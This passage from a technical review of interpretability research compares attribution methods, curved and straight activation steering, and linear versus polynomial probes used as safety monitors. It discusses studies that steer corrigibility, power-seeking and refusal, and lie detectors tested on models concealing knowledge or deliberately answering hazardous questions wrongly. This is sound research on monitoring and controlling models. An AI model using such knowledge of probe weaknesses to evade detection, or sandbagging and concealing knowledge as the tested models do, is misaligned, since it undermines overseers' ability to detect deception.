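|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without Hessian sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without masking effect | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without attention gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAgent, the best other method | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The Hessian accounts for about half of HETA's lead over ReAgent on these measures, but removing it hurts performance less than removing either of the other parts. On GPT-J, replacing the Hessian term with squared gradients, which are first-order, lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52 and nearly halved the running time. Second derivatives therefore seem to help, even though the method uses only each token's own curvature.

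Several inconsistencies reduce confidence in these results. On the dataset with irrelevant stories, the main measure is the total attribution on the evidence minus that on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and add up to 1, so this measure cannot exceed 1, yet the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. Three versions of HETA on GPT-J have the same running times and deletion scores with 512-token inputs as with 1,024-token inputs. Setting $\beta$ to zero should isolate the Hessian, but it gives the same results as a version described as also lacking the attention gate.

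### What faithfulness metrics measure

No one knows the true importance of each word in a real prompt, so researchers usually evaluate attributions by removing words. *Noiser* (2025) describes two standard tests. Comprehensiveness removes the high-scoring words, which should change the prediction a lot, and sufficiency keeps only those words, which should change it little. HETA's main metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, are versions of these tests that randomly mask parts of each token's vector according to its score.

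With soft masking, the result depends on the sizes of a method's scores as well as on how it ranks the words. Suppose one method gives ten words scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and another squares those scores. The rankings are identical, but a test that masks in proportion to the scores removes 55% of the input on average for the first method and 38.5% for the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticises Soft-NC and Soft-NS for this kind of unfairness and proposes adjusting for the expected loss of information.

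This could explain why HETA's lead varies so much between metrics. With GPT-J on the long-range dataset, its Soft-NC score was 10.3, five times the best competing score of 2.05. When Pramanik and colleagues deleted words by rank instead, HETA scored 0.60. GiLOT, a method they added for this comparison, scored 0.59, and integrated gradients scored 0.52.

Removing words also produces text unlike what the model normally reads. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) notes that when a test cuts an explanation short, the prediction may change because the remaining text is incomplete or nonsensical. For image models, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong attribution method, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing metrics. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids shortening the prompt by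 comparing the response's probability given the actual token with its probability when that position could hold any token in the vocabulary.

Removal tests also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so they can miss interactions. If two sentences each contain the answer, either one is enough (an OR gate), and a test that deletes one at a time will wrongly find both unimportant. The model may also have learned the answer in training and use neither sentence.

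Comparing interactions with human judgements avoids some of these problems, but the choice of baseline matters. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) makes this comparison for pairs of related words in eight Gemma 3 models. Its first-order baseline adds the two words' signed scores before taking the absolute value, so a pair with scores of 1 and −1 gets 0, whereas adding the absolute values would give 2. The paper uses the signed sum because it exposes what first-order scores miss, but that choice also makes the baseline easier to beat.

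Attribution methods can also improve on older gradient methods without second derivatives. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses first derivatives to measure a token's influence on the whole predicted distribution or on the model's uncertainty. In tests that remove tokens, these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### When interactions changed an interpretation

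Integrated Hessians helped explain why two sentiment models disagreed about "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, was 98.2% confident that the review was positive, and a simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that it was negative. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", whereas the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This may explain DistilBERT's higher accuracy, but Janizek and colleagues already knew which model was more accurate.

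The clearest case of new information from Integrated Hessians comes from a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Single-input scores showed that venetoclax mattered most, but its effect varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin, and external data confirmed this interaction.

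The best example for a language model is an altered trolley problem that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model called the statement "You should not pull the lever" false 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular single-word method, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" and suggested that the final sentence helped the model answer correctly. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues inferred that the model may have been responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Describing the same situation without those words would test this.

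Such an explanation may not apply to other models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared the interactions behind individual predictions in pairs of language models and found 2 to 22 that the models shared and 58 to 78 that they did not. The shared interactions tended to involve fewer words.

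## Steering along straight and curved paths

Attribution methods explain an output a model has already produced, but steering changes the output by changing an activation, so an error in the linear approximation becomes an error in the model's behaviour. The usual method adds the same vector to every activation. If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points off the curve.

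### Cutting across a ring

Suppose again that the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22). Its angle is right, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its distance from the centre is only about 0.22, instead of 1 as for every natural activation.

The effect on the output depends on the later layers. Suppose they score each day by the dot product of its position with the activation, multiply the scores by 5 and apply a softmax. The point on the circle midway between Tuesday and Wednesday gives each of those days 48%. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday gives them 29% each, Monday and Thursday 14% each, and the other three days the remaining 14%. If the later layers instead read each day along its own perpendicular direction, the midpoint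 of the line is half Monday and half Thursday, and Tuesday and Wednesday never appear along the line.

Short straight steps end much closer to a curved path than long ones. A short step of length $\delta$ along the tangent of a circle with radius $r$ ends about $\delta^2/(2r)$ outside the circle. On the unit circle, a step of 0.2 ends 0.02 outside, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. A steering vector can therefore work well at low strength even if the representation is curved.

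### Manifold steering

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compares steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. The researchers took activations from layer 28, close to the output, and reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages in order. The curve is closed for days and months and open for letters and ages.

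They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. They averaged the outputs for each answer and took square roots before fitting the spline, because this turns the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, into an ordinary distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\rVert$$

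It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

To steer from an average activation $h_0$ to another, $h_1$, the two methods use

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $s$ converts a position along the curve into an activation, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the endpoints. Linear steering mixes the activations themselves. Manifold steering mixes their positions along the curve, so every intermediate point stays on it.

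Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. They call these jumps teleportation. Near the middle of the straight line, tokens unrelated to the question sometimes had higher probability than any single answer.

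The table shows three comparisons. The first two columns of numbers give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The next two give the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, between the steered outputs and the output curve, with lower values meaning more natural outputs. The last two come from a reverse test.

| Task | Distance along curve | Straight-line distance | Score, curved path | Score, straight path | Reverse test, $R^2$ | Straight path, $R^2$ |
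|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the reverse test, the researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. They call the result a pullback path. The $R^2$ columns show how closely this path and the straight line follow the activation curve.

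Some of these results follow from how the curves were built. The activation curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday has to visit activations that yield those answers. A zigzag of straight segments through the same averages would visit them too. The correlations of 0.999 are also weaker evidence than they look. If every age had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the outputs for different ages never overlapped, neither space would contain a smooth curve. But the length of a zigzag through the ages in order would still be proportional to the age difference in both spaces, so the correlation would be exactly 1.

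The reverse test is better evidence because the search does not use the activation curve. Many different activations could produce the same output, yet the search found ones near the natural curve. However, the search was limited to the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most, which left fewer activations to choose from. The match was also much weaker in the test on ages.

### Grids, a video model and uncertain beliefs

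The approach extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a list of the words visited on a long random walk across it. The model learned which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predicted position vertically and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, while straight paths again produced jumps.

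They also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. The car in the generated frames moved smoothly up the hill when they steered along the curve, but became blurred and then jumped to its destination when they steered along the straight line. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve. For straight-line distances the correlation was 0.06, because the activation curve folds back and puts the two ends of the track close together. But the frames are stronger evidence than these correlations, because both curves come from the same activations. The researchers computed each output, a distribution over positions, from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position.

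Curved paths also helped when the quantity being steered was the model's own estimate. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, steering in a straight line widened the predicted distribution, while steering along the fitted curve largely preserved its width. A second method, which interpolated between probes for neighbouring means, also preserved the width, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

A wide distribution partway along a straight path is not always unnatural, however. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted distribution widened by itself and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Gupta and colleagues also found that sentences expressing uncertainty about the day move activations towards the centre of the weekday ring. So some points on a straight path may resemble states where the model is unsure. Reaching such a point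 is a failure if the aim was to produce Wednesday, but not if it was to produce doubt between Monday and Thursday.

### Curveball steering

Personality traits and attitudes have no natural order, like that of calendar dates, for a spline to follow. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for steering along curved paths that needs only examples with and without a behaviour. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which expands each activation with products of its entries and then applies ordinary PCA in the expanded space. For example, $(a_1, a_2)$ gains entries for $a_1^2$, $a_1a_2$ and $a_2^2$. The kernel $k(x,y) = (x\cdot y+\gamma)^p$, with $p$ equal to 2 or 3, gives the dot products in that space without computing every entry.

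The steering direction in this reduced space is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of example. For each generated token, the method maps the current activation into the space, moves it a chosen amount along this direction, and maps it back with an approximate inverse. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the reduced space could not represent.

A step of fixed size in the expanded space changes each activation differently. If one of the expanded entries is $a^2$, raising it by 1 moves $a$ from 1 to 1.41, or from 3 to 3.16. An ordinary steering vector would change $a$ by the same amount in both cases.

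Raval and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in 512 dimensions, with two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere. They set the curvature $\kappa$ by giving the sphere a radius of $10/\kappa$. Below $\kappa = 2$, straight and curved steering performed similarly. Above about $\kappa = 8$, straight steering collapsed because it pushed points far off the surface. Above $\kappa = 10$, curved steering moved points only about a third as far off the surface as straight steering did. Curved steering also came at least as close to the target group as straight steering in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and steering strength.

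Raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 8 shrinks the sphere's radius from 100 to 1.25, so a step of the same length becomes 80 times as large relative to the radius. Because the experiment changes both curvature and relative step size, the collapse at $\kappa = 8$ is not a general threshold.

For real models, the evidence of curvature is weaker. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations to a few numbers and rebuild them. They then compared the distance between compressed activations along the learned surface with the straight-line distance through the compressed space. They took ratios of the first to the second well above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But as they define it, the ratio also depends on the scale of the compressed space. If the network rebuilt a flat surface by multiplying every coordinate by 10, the ratio would be 10.

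The steering results don't depend on that measurement. The table's upper four rows show the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The lower four show the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free-form text.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
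| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering beat straight steering on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on only three of the eight tone comparisons. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Phi. The straight vector barely worked in Phi for any of the four multiple-choice behaviours, so part of that gain could be due to a badly chosen layer or strength for the baseline.

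To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues divided Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one, which suggests that a single vector is a compromise. But corrigibility in Llama is the only multiple-choice case where the single vector outperformed the curved method, so varied local directions are not enough for the curved method to help.

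The results fit better with another measurement, the rank correlation between the size of the curved method's step at each activation and the distance to the paired example of the opposite kind. This correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which curved steering helped both models, −0.42 for corrigibility, and between 0.00 and 0.14 for the four tones. The paper proposes checking it before choosing a method, but with only eight behaviours, the idea that it predicts when curved steering helps is still a hypothesis.

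### Measurements that predicted unreliable steering

Braun tested ordinary steering on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, to find out why it works for some behaviours and fails for others. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the behaviour. Two measurements on the examples used to build the steering vector predicted these differences between behaviours.

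The steering vector is the average of the differences between paired activations. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the steering vector shorter. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

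The second predictor is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering direction. Braun projected them onto the line through their averages and computed the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions on the line. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both are 2, $d'$ is 1, and a random positive example lies beyond a random negative one only 76% of the time, assuming normal distributions. Higher values went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

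Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of a nonlinear representation. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Suppose every difference contained the same useful vector of length 1, plus unrelated content of length 3 that was perpendicular to it and different for each pair. The average cosine would be only about 0.32, even though a single direction represented the behaviour and adding it would work.

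Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. Agreement still helps to predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but raising it by changing the prompts did not clearly make them easier to steer.

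### Failures without a curved representation

Poor estimation of the steering vector was probably not the main problem in these experiments. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500, and Braun used 250. Vectors from different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with each other, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

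Excessive strength is a more common cause. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which steers a model's tendency to agree with the user, reports that at least 88% of responses remained valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% at a strength of 4. This happens even when the representation is straight, because natural activations occupy only part of the line and a large step goes beyond that part.

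Adding a vector changes both the length and the angle of an activation. In seven models, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes worked about as well after all activations were rescaled to the same length, while probes given only the length performed near chance. This suggests that the concepts it tested were encoded mostly in the angle. Adding (0, 1) to the activation (1, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding the same vector again turns it by only another 18 degrees. Doubling the strength then less than doubles the effect, and the increased length may have effects of its own.

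Entanglement means that changing one behaviour changes another. The sycophancy study found that its steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for flattering agreement and for agreement with true statements, so a vector meant to stop flattery can also make a model deny facts. Behaviours can be entangled even when their vectors barely overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference, whose cosine similarities were at most 0.086. Steering with them still produced overlapping changes in behaviour, so the overlap must arise in the later layers or from how the researchers measured the traits.

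The right steering direction may also depend on context. In OthelloGPT, the direction for "black" reverses with every turn, so a single steering vector would fail half the time even though the underlying representation is linear. Curveball's clusters could reflect the same problem, since several flat clusters can each need a different vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) addresses this problem by learning an intervention that varies with the context.

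Sometimes a model represents a concept in a form that does not yet affect the output. Across 24 families of binary concepts, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found stronger steering at layers where the concept could already be decoded with the model's output matrix. Some concepts were present in earlier layers, but steering had an effect only in late ones. A linear method applied at the wrong layer can therefore fail in a way that looks like nonlinear encoding.

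### Sensitive directions inside a steering vector

Downstream curvature can make steering unreliable even if the activations themselves lie on a straight line. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured it with what they call the steering Hessian. They chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and took second derivatives of its negative log-probability with respect to the steering vector. Using Hessian-vector products on 12 prompts, they estimated the 15 directions $e_i$ with the strongest curvature and removed them from the vector:

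$$v_{\text{cleaned}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (e_i\cdot v)\,e_i$$

The removed part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector still pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.974). Yet it did better than the original in all 25 tests on generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in three models. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B, standard vectors meant to strengthen refusals lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vectors raised it to 88–98%.

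The most sensitive directions overlapped with the directions of greatest variation among activations no more than two random sets of directions would. The correction therefore does not reflect the shape of the activation manifold, and fitting a curve to natural activations would not have found it.

Azizi and colleagues show that the Hessian has two parts. The part they expect to dominate comes from the curvature of the log-probability itself and would be present even if all later layers were linear, so a direction can be sharp without those layers being strongly nonlinear. If so, the sharp directions are mainly those that change the logits most. Removing them also reduces the intervention's effect on the output distribution. In Llama, the difference between the steered and unsteered distributions fell to between a quarter and a third of its original size. Some of the gain may come from avoiding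 excessively strong steering, although weaker steering alone would be unlikely to turn a fall in refusals into a rise.

Their claim that sharp directions reverse behaviour is less well supported. They steered with the removed part alone and counted a trial as reversed if the desired token was then less likely than an opposing one. That happened in 53–100% of trials, but random directions also did this in 60–86% of trials in most settings. The measure doesn't compare the result with the unsteered model, which may already have preferred the opposing token.

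### From weekdays to honesty

The best evidence for curved steering comes from days, months, letters and ages, whose values have a known order and appear directly as answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say that the geometry of abstract traits such as refusal and sycophancy might not be inferable from behaviour in the same way, since this has yet to be tested. The eight behaviours in the Curveball experiments did not include honesty, and the mixed results for tone give little reason to assume that honesty would benefit from curved steering.

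The importance of the path also depends on the purpose of steering. A straight line and a curve between two averages have the same endpoints, so they differ only in between. For weekdays, the intermediate points correspond to other days, and outputting Tuesday on the way from Monday to Thursday is clearly better than skipping the days between. When steering a model from dishonest to honest answers, the endpoint matters most. The path would matter if honesty came in degrees, or if a step that suits one activation pushed another past the natural range.

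Straight steering already gives usable control over at least one related trait, sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for personas, such as critical characters. In Gemma, sycophancy was clearly lower than with random vectors by a strength of 1,000, and the difference was largest at 2,000. Qwen responded more steeply, and some of its outputs degraded at a strength of 500. Any curved method therefore has to improve on a baseline that works over a fair range of strengths, although these results don't establish that sycophancy is linearly encoded.

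Steering honesty along a curve would also require a way to define the curve. Manifold steering requires knowing the labelled values, their order, and whether they form a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the labels and the order. It trains a network to encode activations so that the distances between the codes match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The steering path is the shortest one as measured by distances between codes, so it avoids unnecessary changes in the output.

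On the tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, this method's outputs scored as 12 times more natural for weekdays and 2.4 times for months, but it did worse than the existing methods on letters and ages. The comparison is uneven, because the new method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation while the others change only 64 dimensions. Versions of the new method limited to 64 dimensions had no such advantage. The method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week. No comparable list of tokens separates honest from dishonest answers, because the same word can be either, depending on the question.

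### Data and computing costs

The methods differ widely in what they need before anyone can steer with them.

| Method | What the researcher must supply | Data used | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | Examples with and without the behaviour | 20–250 pairs | Almost none |
| Removing sharp directions | The same, and a target token | 20 pairs and 12 prompts | Under 2 minutes per layer |
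| Manifold steering | Labelled values and their order | Averages for 7 to about 91 values | Fitting a spline |
| Learned distances (Oozeer and colleagues) | A list of possible answers | About 1,000–1,100 activations per task | Training a network, with a target of under 12 hours on one GPU |
| Curveball | Examples with and without the behaviour | 8,000–10,000 conversations | Fitting kernel PCA, then mapping each token's activation there and back |

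The data can also be less varied than the totals suggest. Oozeer and colleagues' 1,029 weekday activations came from 49 distinct facts, each phrased in 21 ways. For Curveball, the original collections held only 200 to 300 examples per behaviour, so Raval and colleagues had a language model write thousands more. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters because the geometric analysis took too much computation for larger ones.

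## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on safety data

Curved steering methods usually need more data or computation than ordinary steering vectors, so before using one for honesty or refusal, researchers would benefit from knowing whether models encode such concepts nonlinearly. They can look for nonlinear encoding without changing the model's behaviour by training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and comparing their accuracy. If the nonlinear probe is more accurate, it is the better detector, but the model may still encode the concept linearly.

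### When the probe does the computing

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and its activation has two entries. The first, $t$, is +1 if the model believes the statement and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $r$, is +1 if the model answers "true" and −1 if it answers "false". The model is lying when $t$ and $r$ differ, which is the same exclusive-or pattern as in the Othello example. The two kinds of lie, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are at opposite corners of a square, so no linear probe can separate them from honest answers.

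A quadratic probe can do it with a single squared term:

$$\tfrac12\,(t-r)^2 - 1$$

This equals 1 for both kinds of lie and −1 for both kinds of honest answer.

The quadratic probe detects every lie, but the model may never have represented the fact that it was lying. The model stores a belief and an answer, and the probe compares them, much as the nonlinear Othello probe probably combined owner and turn. This doesn't matter for a safety monitor, which only has to classify correctly. But the probe's success shows only that the activation contains both the belief and the answer, not how the model encodes lying. If a probe can be arbitrarily complex, even that kind of evidence loses its value, as Sutter and colleagues showed for alignment maps.

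### Control tasks

Giving a probe a task that the model cannot have learned is one way to test how much the probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* with ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that was the same in every context, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

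A linear probe on ELMo got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer to a few dozen neurons or fewer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, didn't consistently improve selectivity.

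In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe also often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct label was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them itself.

Nonlinear probes did have an advantage on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. They were compared with a bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' activations through a matrix, $h_i^{\top} A\, h_j$, and is linear in each of them. After tuning for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe reached 92.8% accuracy and the bilinear one 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function. However, the nonlinear probe's selectivity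 was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own method, which extracts labels by prompting the model, got 74.5% of random labels right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the paper, but the other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results give some support to this doubt. The same linear probe got 71.2% of random labels right from ELMo's first layer but about 65% from its second, so the score also depends on how easily the word being processed can be identified from a layer.

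A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often than patches from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled versions, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

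A fair comparison of linear and nonlinear probes also requires training both on the same examples, layers, and tokens, tuning them equally carefully, and testing them on data unlike the training data. Most studies of harmful prompts and lies test on new data but do not use control tasks, so they provide better evidence about how well probes detect these than about how models encode them.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

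Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe by adding products of the activation's entries. A full quadratic term, $a^{\top} W a$, has a weight for every pair of entries. For Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 entries, that is about 29 million weights, and a full fifth-order term would need more than $10^{18}$. They therefore restrict each term to a low-rank form:

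$$P_n(a) = w_0 + w \cdot a + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot a)^k$$

The term of order $k$ is a weighted sum of $R$ linear functions of the activation, each raised to the power $k$, with weights $\lambda$. The lie detector above has this form, with one linear function, given by $u = (1, -1)$, and $\lambda = \frac12$. With $R = 64$, the fifth-order probe for Gemma has about 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe.

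The researchers train the probe one term at a time. They fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze it, then train the quadratic term to improve the combined prediction, freeze that, and continue up to the fifth order. Stopping after any term therefore still leaves a working probe. A monitor can stop after the linear term if the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, and compute the next term only for unclear cases. In many of their tests, this matched the full probe's performance while using little more compute on average than the linear probe. When they trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

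The second derivatives of the quadratic term can be read directly from its weights, so finding which entries interact doesn't require estimating a Hessian. Two different entries $i$ and $j$ contribute $2 W_{ij}\, a_i a_j$ to the score. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and quadratic terms together gave a score of 18.11, and the strongest pairs contributed 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that a dense set of such tiny contributions is hard for people to interpret.

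### Small gains on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. It mixes harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a classifier. Every probe takes as input the average activation over a prompt's tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, which are high only if a probe detects most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. The bilinear probe here uses only pairwise products, and the MLP probe has about as many parameters as the fifth-order one.

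| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The fifth-order probe beats the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On a test set of this size, a one-point difference in accuracy is about 17 prompts. For Qwen3-30B, the fifth-order probe led by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training collection, but had almost no lead on the test prompts.

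The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of probe. Oldfield and colleagues tried two layers per model for the table. They also searched more layers of Llama-3.2-3B, and layer 12 had the best validation score for both kinds of probe. At that layer, the linear probe scores 84.62 on the test prompts and the fifth-order probe scores 84.78, a gap of 0.16 points compared with 1.24 in the table. The linear probe at layer 12 also scores slightly higher than the fifth-order probe does in the table.

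At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the fifth-order probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest gains of any harm category, and each category contains only a fraction of the test prompts, so some of the difference may be luck.

The fifth-order probe's most convincing advantage appeared on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, it caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 78.7% and 12.5% for the linear probe. A different threshold alone can't explain both improvements. But this test, too, used layer 40 of Gemma, where the linear probe scored 86.86 on WildGuardMix, below its 88.03 at layer 32.

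Probes for truthfulness show a similar pattern. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that adding a hidden layer of 128 neurons to a linear probe raised the AUROC for medical statements by 0.037 on average, and that the two probes' confidence intervals were clearly separate in only one of 16 conditions. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes for hallucination (false or made-up answers) on English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. MLP probes rarely did much better than linear ones, and they did much worse in some conditions with few examples, most likely because they overfitted.

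### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

If deception is encoded nonlinearly, a quadratic probe should find lies that a linear probe misses. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful answers and lies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. In one, the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human. In another, it concealed that it knew the user's gender. The other two put the model in a harmful context, where it either chose wrong answers to hazardous questions or denied knowing the answers.

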